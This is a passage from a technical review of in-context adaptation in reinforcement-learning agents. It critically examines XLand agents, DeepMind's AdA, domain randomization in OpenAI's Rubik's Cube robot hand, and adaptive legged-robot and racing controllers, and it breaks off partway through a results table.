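The player earns 1 at each step when at least one option in its goal is satisfied, and 0 otherwise, for 900 steps (two minutes). In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. About 200 predicates can be combined into more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Many of these games differ only in details such as the colour of a sphere, which pose no new problem for a network that can already read the goal and find the object named in it.

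The agent receives a first-person image, some information about what it is holding, and its own goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward as input. It therefore can't learn from reward within a task, as an RL² agent can, and has to judge from the image whether it has reached its goal.

### Choosing tasks and training in generations

Most randomly drawn XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. Before accepting a task for training, the program runs both the agent and a policy that acts at random on it ten times each. It keeps the task if the agent seldom scores very well and usually beats the random policy, and if the random policy scores poorly. Thresholds define "seldom", "usually" and "poorly", and they change during training. Stooke and colleagues train several agents side by side. When one agent is better than another on every measure,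 a slightly altered copy of the better agent and its thresholds replaces the weaker one.

DeepMind repeated this training for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, the agents trained on a different reward. Once an agent had reached its goal, it earned reward for undoing it, then for reaching it again, and so on. This encouraged agents to change things in the world, whereas the ordinary reward can make it safer to leave them alone.

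In a setup like that of the third generation, removing the task selection cut the score at the 10th percentile of tasks by about 65 percent. An agent trained from scratch with neither the task selection nor the special reward learned no meaningful policy. It had the same enormous space of tasks available, so a diverse supply of tasks did not produce a capable agent by itself.

### What the 2021 agent could do

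The test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-player policies, giving 11,746 held-out tasks from a generator much like the one used in training. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of them, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that people could not have solved the rest either. But a task counted even if the agent earned reward for only a single step. After two generations, agents already earned some reward in 91 percent of tasks, while their 10th-percentile score was only 23 percent of the reference score, which came from the best mixture of earlier agents. By the fifth generation, the 10th-percentile score had risen to 82 percent of the reference and the median to 112 percent.

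The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. One task required the agent to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly brought the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it happened on the right arrangement and left it alone, so it must have recognised the solution from the image. Stooke and colleagues suggest that experimenting like this may be a general fallback when the agent can't solve a task directly. A random search that stops at success would look much the same, and the example doesn't show that the agent used one failed arrangement to choose the next.

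In another task the agent had to reach a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation the generator never produced in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the edge of the floor, froze the slab with its gadget and walked up. The researchers again offer two possible explanations. The agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or it may move objects around when it has no better option. It failed at tasks that needed several ramps, and it fell into inescapable chasms, which the training worlds did not contain.

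Further training helped with some of these limits. The researchers trained the agent for another 100 million steps, or about half an hour, on individual hand-made tasks. Its average reward rose from 39 to 77 percent of the maximum of 900, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9 percent. One task required leading another player, who follows the agent around, to a particular floor. The agent had never managed this before this extra training, because it did not experiment with how the other player would respond. The improvement shows that the broad training had left the agent with skills it could reuse, although it came from further training and not from in-context adaptation.

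One mark of agency is pursuing a goal as circumstances change, and the agent did this well. In 500 tasks, the researchers changed its goal partway through, which had never happened in training. It then scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory they had wiped at that moment. The agent follows whatever goal it receives, but it is a separate question whether such a goal counts as its own.

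### Looking inside the 2021 agent

To find out what information the agent's network held, Stooke and colleagues recorded its activations over 30,000 episodes of test tasks. They used a Kohonen network, which arranges a fixed number of reference points on a flat map so that nearby points represent similar activations. They assigned each recorded moment to its closest point and checked whether moments with a given property, such as "the agent is holding something", clustered at particular points. They counted the network as holding information about a property if they could identify the property from the map with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates when it was true and when it was false) of at least 80 percent.

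The map showed whether the agent was holding an object, whether the attempt had just begun, and whether the agent was in a rewarding state. It did not show the status of every predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. The researchers find the rewarding state significant because the agent has to infer it without receiving its reward. But their training method included an extra task in which the network predicted whether the predicates relevant to its goal were true, so reward and varied tasks were not the only source of this information.

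In another example, an agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its internal estimate of the reward for another option, putting the pyramid next to the sphere, jumped, and it took the pyramid there instead. Stooke and colleagues say this hints at intentional decisions. But they had built the network to estimate a value for each option and switch to a better one, so the example shows a built-in comparison working well rather than one created by training on diverse tasks.

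### AdA's tasks

The Adaptive Agents Team's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, an agent trained in XLand 2.0. This environment extends XLand mainly by adding production rules. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube and a new black cube when they come near each other. The game can hide an entire rule, an object in it, or the relation that triggers it.

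To make a task, the generator picks a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that lead to the objects the goal requires. It then adds as many as ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce nothing useful. A player who tries every combination will probably trigger a dead end and lose objects. XLand-MiniGrid copies this scheme.

A training episode has one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. Every trial starts from the same state, except that the agent may face a different way, so what it learns about the rules or the positions of objects remains true in later trials. Like an RL² agent, AdA receives its last action and reward. It also receives the goal, any visible rules, and the number of trials and amount of time left.

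### How AdA learns across tasks

The team generated a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. AdA chose its training tasks from this pool by a version of prioritized level replay, the curriculum that Jiang tested on Procgen. Ideally, such a curriculum would pick tasks with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent actually gets. The best possible reward is unknown, so the team used the error in the agent's own forecasts instead:

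$$\left|\, r_t + \gamma \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t \,\right|$$

Here $\hat{v}_t$ is the agent's estimate at step t of the reward still to come. If the estimate is accurate, it should equal the next reward plus the discounted next estimate. A large error suggests the agent still has something to learn. The team averaged the error over the last trial only, since errors in earlier trials may just reflect exploration. AdA trained only on tasks from an archive of the 1,000 with the highest scores, and new candidates kept replacing the lowest-scoring tasks in it.

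AdA uses a Transformer-XL for memory, a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps and uses them when it processes new steps. It stores activations for 300 steps at each of six layers. Each stored activation already contains information from earlier steps, so the memory can in principle reach back 1,800 steps, the length of six of the longest trials.

The learning algorithm, Muesli, trains the network to predict its rewards, its future return and its own action probabilities for the current step and the next four. The error for rewards is

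$$\mathcal{L}_r^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat{r}_i^{\,t} - r_{t+i}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{r}_i^{\,t}$ is the reward that the network predicts at step t for i steps later. Muesli also makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the network expected. The team calls this model-based reinforcement learning, but the model predicts only quantities useful for choosing actions, not what the agent will see next.

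Training a large network from scratch worked badly, so for its first 4 billion steps AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent already trained on the same kind of tasks, a method called distillation. The main single-player version then continued to 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at the agent's rate of 7.5 steps per second. This took four weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, after a week spent training the smaller agent. AdA was still improving when training stopped.

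*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes AdA as a transformer version of VariBAD, a method in which part of the network produces an explicit probability distribution over descriptions of the task. However, AdA's designers say they used the set-up of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, and they list VariBAD among the alternatives. The difference matters for interpreting AdA, because researchers know which part of a VariBAD agent to examine for its beliefs about the task. In AdA as its designers describe it, any such beliefs would be somewhere in the memory, in a form that nobody specified.

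### Wrong Pair Disappears

In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the hand-made tasks used to test AdA, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right objects meet, and the other destroys objects the player needs. The landscape has drops the player can't climb back up, and only part of it is visible at a time.

On the first trial, AdA has no information about which objects belong together. It tries combinations until it either finds the solution or reaches a dead end that makes the task unsolvable for the rest of that trial. The reset then restores the objects, but AdA keeps its memory of the failure. It may still be exploring on the second trial. Once it has found the right combination, it takes fewer detours on later trials as it collects the correct objects and joins them in the right way. In episodes of eight trials, its reward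 on the last trial comes close to that of a version of AdA that the team had trained further on the hand-made tasks.

The team's pictures of this task each show the last trial of a separate episode, and those episodes had different numbers of trials. A video shows every trial of one three-trial episode. Treating the pictures as successive stages is reasonable on average, because AdA scores the same on the first trial whether it has one trial or eight. But these are examples and don't show how often AdA follows this sequence.

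### Scores on held-out tasks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with landscapes and games that were not in the training pool. The team ran episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and recorded the reward on the last trial. AdA had never trained on episodes of 8 or 13 trials. It improved with more trials on over 80 percent of the tasks, and the gain from one trial to two was particularly large. With only one trial, it did as well as an agent that had trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt had not reduced its zero-shot generalisation.

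To compare tasks with very different rewards, the team divided each score by the highest last-trial reward of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means doing as well as the fine-tuned agent, whose reward may be well below the best possible on tasks it plays badly.

The 80 percent also covers different kinds of learning. Objects start in the same places on every trial, and some tasks show the player all the rules, so an agent could improve just by remembering where things were. Four of the hand-made tasks better separate this from discovering the rules. They have the same landscape, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In one of them, where two objects of the same colour have to meet, the team saw AdA try different objects to find out which rule to trigger.

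A separate version of AdA trained half the time on cooperative tasks for two players. When it played with a copy of itself, it improved with more trials on almost 90 percent of held-out tasks. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies did much better than one AdA with a partner acting at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divided the work. Two skilled players who ignored each other might also finish sooner, but that can't explain the results on another task, where the players had to pass three objects in a particular order over an opaque wall between them. They did this better in longer episodes.

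### The comparison with people

The claim of "human-timescale" adaptation is based on 30 hand-made single-player tasks. The Adaptive Agents Team had 100 people play them after 23 practice tasks. Because people remember earlier episodes, each person did each task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. An average of about 19 people completed each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and the standard scale measured them against a fine-tuned AdA. The team therefore also divided each group's scores by its own maximum. This makes it easier to compare how quickly each group approached its best performance, but no longer shows which group performed better.

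The timescale also covers only learning on the new task. People already had a lifetime of experience with objects and space, and AdA had centuries of simulated play in XLand itself. The comparison supports the claim that, after this preparation, AdA needs about as many trials as a person to improve at an unfamiliar XLand task, but it doesn't show that AdA learns as efficiently as people over its whole training.

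People and AdA each solved some tasks that the other could not. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching or picking up either one destroys it. People solved the task by pushing the objects with a third, but AdA did not solve it. The team notes that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA still failed after a person demonstrated the solution in the first trial, so its failure to discover the solution does not fully explain the result. AdA did solve a crowded construction task that people could not, even though all the rules were visible, probably because the task required very precise control.

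### What the ablations changed

The team then repeated the training with one ingredient changed at a time.

| What varied | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Type of memory | A plain recurrent network did not adapt. Adding attention to stored activations recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. |
| Choice of training tasks | Both curricula did much better than drawing tasks uniformly. Prioritized level replay did best, especially with many trials. |
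| Size of the transformer, 6 to 265 million weights | Larger networks scored higher, and the gain was larger when the agent had more trials. |
| Reach of the memory, 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory raised scores, again more so with more trials. |
| Number of tasks in the pool, 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a wider gap for the larger network. |

Larger networks also take more computing to run. When the team gave every size the same amount of computing, a transformer with about 57 million weights did best. Without distillation, the version with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million.

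Agents trained on up to six trials per episode stopped improving after 13 trials. Those trained on up to 24 kept improving for longer, and those that also had a longer memory could adapt for over half an hour. A longer memory alone did not help. As with Lange and Sprekeler's grid agents, the length of an episode affected how the agent learned within it, even though the variety of tasks stayed the same.

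The comparisons of memory types and curricula also show that task diversity alone can't explain adaptation. All the networks compared were trained on tasks from the same pool of 25 billion, but the plain recurrent network still failed to adapt.

### Did the number of tasks cause the adaptation?

The comparison of task pools comes closest to a direct test. The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the large pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The team trained networks of two sizes on each pool for 25 billion steps. The larger pool helped most on the harder tasks, and the team infers that large networks are especially prone to overfit a small pool.

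But 200 million tasks is already a large pool. Kirsch and colleagues' networks began to learn new tasks when trained on about 8,000 tasks, and Raventós and colleagues found a threshold below 33,000. Testing whether AdA has such a threshold would require training it on far fewer tasks, say 100 or 10,000. The experiment shows that a huge pool gives better adaptation than a large one, but not that diversity turns an agent that can't adapt into one that can.

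The pool sizes also exaggerate the difference in what the networks experienced. In this comparison, the curriculum ran each accepted task for 30 episodes, and a trial lasts at least 75 steps, so in 25 billion steps a network could train on at most about 11 million accepted tasks, a small part of either pool. The networks differed in how often they met the same games and worlds. If the curriculum accepted games evenly, each game came up at most about 220 times with the small pool and 22 times with the large one, and each world at most about 2,800 and 220 times. The relevant change is therefore roughly tenfold in games and in worlds, rather than 125-fold in tasks.

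Worlds and games increased together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Seth and colleagues separated layouts from recipes in Banyan and found that only more varied recipe structures helped agents remember earlier tasks. In XLand, new landscapes might mainly improve navigation, and new games might improve the search for hidden rules.

The test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so a larger training pool also contains games closer to each test game. A network that recognised the most similar training game would therefore score better with a larger pool, even if it were no better at learning. In the limits derived by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the closer matches would shrink the mismatch term B, which affects recognition but not learning. Similarity to training games is less likely to explain results on the hand-made tasks, but the team reports comparing the pools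 on the generated ones.

Two details of the training add some uncertainty. For the first 4 billion steps, every network in the comparison imitated a teacher trained on the small pool, which may have changed the size of the difference. The team also trained only one network per condition. It had checked five training runs of one version of AdA, whose median scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, and it says the differences in the ablations were considerably larger than one standard deviation. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the large effects, but it is harder to rule out for small ones.

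Another experiment varied how much the landscapes differed while keeping the number of tasks about the same. One group of networks trained in 4,000 different worlds and the other in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects, and both had the same 50,000 games. In the empty room, transformers with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones, while in the varied worlds performance rose up to the largest size tested, 75 million weights. This suggests that large networks need differences that change how the agent has to act, not just more arrangements of objects. However, the two groups had different teachers, and the team acknowledges that it can't separate the teachers' effect from the worlds'.

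### "Hypothesis-driven exploration"

The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". On a weak reading, this means the agent tries different combinations, avoids those that failed and returns to those that worked. The observed behaviour fits this reading well. On a stronger reading, the agent represents possible rules and picks actions because their results would distinguish between those rules.

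Most XLand tasks don't distinguish these readings, because bringing two objects together both tests a rule and may earn reward. In the hand-made task Two Doors, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player can reach only one of them per trial. One bit of memory is enough to solve it, as in the two-door room.

A task in which the agent must give up reward to gain information would be more telling. Suppose that a safe action earns 3 points per trial, while a test earns nothing but reveals how to earn 10 points on every later trial. The safe action is best if there is only one trial, but over eight trials, testing first earns 70 points instead of 24. An agent that explored in this way would score lower on the first trial when the episode was long than when it was short. AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes of one and eight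 trials, even though it could see how many trials were left.

The team's two possible explanations are that giving up early reward is never worthwhile in these tasks, or that training discouraged it by rewarding AdA on every trial and discounting later rewards. In either case, unlike the small agent on the eleven-armed bandit, AdA has not been shown to give up early reward in order to explore.

Demonstrations provide some evidence about what AdA stores. In one experiment, a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's body during the first trial while AdA's memory recorded the observations, and AdA then took over. AdA had never trained this way, yet on the median task it did better than without the demonstration, regardless of the number of trials. When the solution needed no more than two rules, AdA usually triggered the right ones at once. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them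 and went back to exploring. So AdA can use information that its own actions did not produce. The experiment doesn't show whether AdA inferred the rules from the demonstration or imitated what it observed.

The team compared AdA with people and with fine-tuned versions of itself. They didn't compare it with an ideal observer like the one in Alchemy, so we can't tell from the scores whether AdA chooses the most informative test. Information-seeking is one of the marks of agency, and AdA clearly shows the weaker form of it, across far more varied tasks than earlier agents did.

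### After AdA

Much of the later work on in-context reinforcement learning trains on recorded experience, whereas AdA collected its own. In algorithm distillation, for example, a transformer learns to predict the actions in complete records of other agents' training, from their first attempts to their best. To predict these actions well, it has to reproduce the agents' improvement as well as their final skill.

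*Vintix II* (2026) uses a related method, the decision-pretrained transformer, and trains on over 700 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains. It reserves another 46 tasks for testing and reports substantially better performance on unseen tasks than earlier models of this kind. It uses far fewer tasks than AdA, but they come from several domains instead of one generator. The network learns to predict the best action in a situation, given some experience of the task. This resembles the expert-prediction scheme of Ortega and colleagues, so an agent that samples from these predictions would have no reason to act solely to gain information.

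A long history doesn't fit into a transformer's context, so practical systems often drop the oldest part, which may contain something the agent still needs. AdA's designers extended its memory by using a recurrent network to summarise recent history at each step, then storing only some of the steps. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) proposes compressing the older history into a fixed-size memory and compressing it again each time the context fills up.

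Variation in co-players has been explored less. Six of the team's hand-made tasks imitated the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, but in the reported two-player tests, AdA's partner was either a copy of itself or a player acting at random. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests adaptation to other partners in a newer version of Overcooked. It trains in-context learners on records of agents learning to play with a range of teammates, then measures how the learners adapt to their teammates during play.

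## Robots trained in randomized simulations

AdA's designers tested it in the simulator it had trained in, but a robot trained in simulation has to work in the real world, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Real surfaces grip more or less than simulated ones and real motors respond late, so a policy that relies on the simulated values may fail on the real machine. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws new random values for its physics or appearance in each episode, so that the real world may be just one more variation to the policy.

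*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a report from OpenAI, describes a network trained on simulated images to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's Cube. When the training images were not randomized, the network's average error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The network had no memory of earlier images, so it had become robust to changes in appearance without adapting to any of them.

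### Caution or adaptation

A robot's policy can cope with varied physics without adapting. A walking robot could take short, flat steps on every floor, which is slow on a good floor but safe on a slippery one. It could instead estimate how slippery the floor is from how its feet slide, and lengthen its stride if the floor grips. Only the second strategy is in-context adaptation. Either policy might work on a real floor at the first attempt, so successful transfer from simulation does not show which one the training produced.

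Caution has a price. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), domain randomization tends to produce overly conservative policies when the physics or the rewards vary widely. Sometimes no single reaction works at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example in which a controller has to keep a number x near zero. At each step

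$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t$$

where u is the controller's push and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. If the controller does nothing, x grows by 10 percent per step in either case.

A linear controller without memory sets u = kx for some fixed k, so x is multiplied by a + k at each step and shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, that requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1, a k between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k works for both. But a controller that stores the previous position can use the rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which works in both cases. If x starts at 1, its distance from zero goes 1.1, 1.0, 0.87, 0.75 and so on.

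This controller needs its memory, but it doesn't learn anything, since it applies the same rule at the hundredth step as at the second. A policy that uses memory is therefore not necessarily adapting, though memory makes adaptation possible. A controller could do better by using its memory to learn a. If it makes no push at the first step, and there is no noise, the ratio of the second position to the first is exactly a. Its next push can then be −a times the current position, which brings x to zero at the next step. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) also concludes from a theoretical analysis that memory is important in domain randomization.

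### OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues trained a human-like robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. Existing software worked out the solution, and the policy carried out the moves one at a time, either rotating the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. During training, the policy gained 5 points for completing a move and lost 20 for dropping the cube, with smaller rewards for progress. The policy was a recurrent network that received the positions of the fingertips and the cube along with the current goal, but not the simulation's physical parameters, such as friction or the size of the cube.

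Choosing how much to randomize had previously taken the team months of manual tuning. Their new method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. Each physical parameter has a range, which at first has no width. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to an end of its range, draws the others at random, and records how many moves the policy completes. Once it has enough results for that end, the program averages them. It widens the range at that end if the average is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. This is a curriculum, like those in XLand, but it expands the task distribution instead of choosing tasks from a fixed pool.

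The parameters included friction, gravity, the size of the object, delays in the motors and noise in the observations. Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the distribution by the average logarithm of the widths of its d ranges:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of the range for parameter i. An increase of 1 in this measure means that a typical range has become about 2.7 times as wide.

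"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" compared automatic with manual randomization on a simpler task, turning a plain block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. Each policy was tested in 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Randomization in training | Breadth | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
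| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | −0.348 at most | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | longer, at larger scale | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | longer, at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fair comparison is between the policies trained with manual randomization and with large automatic randomization, which had the same training time, network and settings. The manually randomized policy did slightly better in the simulated tests, which used the manual ranges. On the real hand, it averaged 2.7 successes, while the automatically randomized policy averaged 13.3.

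The team had chosen the manual ranges for an earlier version of the robot and simulator, and did not retune them after changing both. An older policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the earlier set-up averaged only 4.0 on the new one. The result is still good evidence for broad ranges, but it probably exaggerates their advantage over well-chosen narrow ones, because the narrow ranges tested no longer fitted the hardware. The automatic method also widened its ranges gradually. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges from the start, those policies learned more slowly in simulation, and the ones with the widest ranges learned slowest. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the order in which the policy encountered the variations.

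The team trained policies for the cube for months, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In each of ten real trials, the hand started with a solved cube and had to apply a fixed scramble of 26 rotations and 17 flips, which is about as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. The best policy completed 26.8 of the 43 moves on average. It got at least halfway in six trials and finished the scramble in two. The cube in these trials had sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With an ordinary cube tracked only by cameras, the same policy averaged 12.8 moves and never finished the scramble.

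### Tests for adaptation in the hand

Akkaya and colleagues expected that a network trained on a broad enough distribution of environments would be unable to store a separate solution for each one, and would learn to adjust instead. Kirsch and colleagues' networks likewise learned to adapt when they had too many training tasks to memorise. The robot hand learns only about physics, and it does so within a single trial, whereas AdA had repeated attempts.

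To look for in-context adaptation, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. These averages include only trials that reached all 50 flips. If they had included the others, trials with difficult physics would have dropped out early, and the policy would have appeared to improve because the remaining trials were easier.

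Only part of the 1.6 seconds is due to learning, because the cube starts each trial in a random position and sits better in the hand after a few flips. The researchers separated these effects by wiping the policy's memory after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth, without moving the cube. The next flip took longer and the policy then sped up again, so it clearly uses what its memory holds, but the delay was much smaller than at the start of the trial.

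In another test, Akkaya and colleagues kept the policy's memory and changed the physics. The time per flip again rose and then fell, and the policy failed more often than after a memory wipe. They suggest that it was still making movements suited to the old physics. A policy relying on a stored estimate would do this, but a sudden change in friction or gravity could also cause failures by upsetting a secure grip.

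When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint partway through a trial, failures rose sharply and then became less frequent. The policy never did quite as well as when the joint was broken from the start, and in both cases it did worse than with an intact hand. They suggest that mid-trial breaks left a lasting gap because the policy's memory may have become less adjustable, or because the policy may have had fewer flips in which to learn about the fault. The falling failure rate is weaker evidence of adaptation than the falling time per flip, because trials with the worst faults may have ended first and left the easier ones.

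All three tests took place in simulation. With the real robot hand, the team noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early on, or after being stuck on one rotation for several seconds, as if information about the cube was missing or lost, but they did not measure this. They also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe, and the policy still completed some moves. Those demonstrations could show robustness as easily as adaptation, since nobody compared the policy with one whose memory had been wiped.

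### What the hand's memory contained

The researchers then trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, it did little better than guessing, but its accuracy for the size of the cube soon passed 80 percent. With eight possible size ranges instead of two, the memory provided about 0.9 bits of information within five seconds, out of the 3 bits needed to identify the range.

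The object's mass was harder to read from the memory when the policy handled a Rubik's Cube than when it handled the plain block. Akkaya and colleagues point out that the block policy tosses the block, so mass matters more to its movements. But tossing an object also reveals more about its mass, so the difference doesn't show that the network selected the information it needed. The probe shares a weakness with Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of memory states, because even an untrained recurrent network can store its inputs. The memory wipes are better evidence that the policy acts on what it stores.

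The experiment most relevant to diversity compared four of the block policies, which were trained with increasing amounts of automatic randomization. After 4.8 seconds, the probe predicted the block's size with an accuracy of 0.68 for the policy with small randomization, 0.75 for medium, 0.79 for large and 0.83 for XL. The policies trained on more varied physics therefore held more information about the block in memory.

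But the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, taken after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, and the XL policy trained for even longer. Diversity and training time therefore rose together, and a network might store more about the block after more training even if the randomization ranges stayed the same. Probing the manually randomized policy, which had trained for as long as the large automatic one, could have helped separate the two causes, but the researchers probed only the other four.

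### Legged robots that infer their surroundings

Training entirely in simulation has since become a widely used way to make controllers for walking robots, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026). Many of these controllers learn to infer their surroundings with more help from their designers than the hand had. An influential method is Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Ashish Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik introduced for four-legged robots in 2021. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, describe how it works. In simulation, an expert policy is given the hidden physical parameters c, and an encoder ψ compresses them into a short list of numbers. After the expert has trained, a second network φ learns to produce the same numbers from h, a record of recent observations and actions:

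$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\psi(c) - \phi(h)\big)^2\right]$$

The real robot then uses φ in place of the expert's encoder. For instance, if its legs sink further than its commands would normally make them, the recent record can indicate a soft surface or a heavy load, even though the robot has no sensor for either.

RMA counts as in-context adaptation because it adjusts while its weights stay fixed. But its designer specifies what is worth remembering, whereas an agent trained with RL² has to discover this from reward alone. In Alchemy, rewarding the network for predicting hidden features helped where task reward had failed, and RMA's training includes similar help. A walking robot that infers friction this way is therefore poor evidence that varied environments produce such inference by themselves.

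Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) returned to the RL² recipe in *LocoFormer*. They point out that earlier walking controllers typically used only a few hundred milliseconds of history, which is too little for a robot with an unfamiliar body. They trained one transformer to control about 100,000 program-generated robots, including two- and four-legged ones with and without wheels, with randomized joints, masses and motors. The transformer's memory reaches back up to about 18 seconds and is kept when the robot falls and restarts, so it can use one trial to improve the next. They rewarded it for following a commanded speed and direction, and penalized things like jerky movement.

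They tested the controller in simulation on models of ten existing robots that had not appeared in training. The score was the average progress towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Controller | Mean score on ten robots | Score on TRON1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
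| Transformer given the body's measurements, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Practice helped little on most robots. It helped more on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, which fell in early trials and then learned to balance. The immediate score may also include adaptation, because the controller can learn about a body in the first seconds of walking. As with AdA, varied training did not help a network with an unsuitable memory, and the recurrent network's average score was far below the transformer's.

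The same controller worked on real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. No three-legged robots had appeared in training. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began swinging its thighs widely enough to move. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell in its first trial and walked steadily in its third. These are individual demonstrations, without success rates, but the delay before each recovery is hard to explain by caution alone. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of computing and the number of layers in the transformer, but did not compare training on 100,000 robots with training on fewer. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the ability depends on the variety of bodies.

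A controller can also handle many bodies without inferring anything about them. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one policy on 50 robot designs and up to 10 million variations of them. They gave the policy a description of each joint, which, like the sign over the correct door in the two-door room, told it what it would otherwise have had to work out. They then left out one design at a time from training and tested the policy on it. Two real four-legged robots walked well, even though one had a spine joint that no training robot had. One humanoid could walk forwards and sideways but often fell when turning or walking backwards, and on another the policy was too unstable to try on the real robot. The training set had 23 humanoid designs and 15 four-legged ones, so a lack of similar examples doesn't explain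 why the humanoids did worse. The reason is probably that balancing on two legs leaves less room for error.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that networks like RMA's only learn correlations between recent history and hidden parameters, and adapt poorly to severe disturbances. Their method records a two-legged robot's movements under the new conditions, uses them to correct a learned model of its physics, and trains the policy further inside that model. They report competitive results with a load of 80 percent of the robot's weight and on an oiled floor. This method is not in-context adaptation, because the further training changes the policy's weights.

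### Racing unseen cars

Tests on real robots rarely compare an adaptive policy with a cautious one that had the same training. Grooten and colleagues, mostly at Sony AI, made this comparison in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked the game's roughly 500 cars by how unusual their mass, length, engine type and other features were. They trained policies on the 400 most typical cars and tested them on the 100 or so most unusual, including a tiny kart and a heavy pickup truck, which is a harder test than choosing the training and test cars at random.

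The SPARC method resembles RMA but trains the expert at the same time as the network that processes the history, which covers the last 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars with which each policy completed a lap. The last column comes from a separate test on the Grand Valley track, before and after an update changed the game's physics.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross | Grand Valley, before and after the update |
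| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 | 93.2 → 74.8 |
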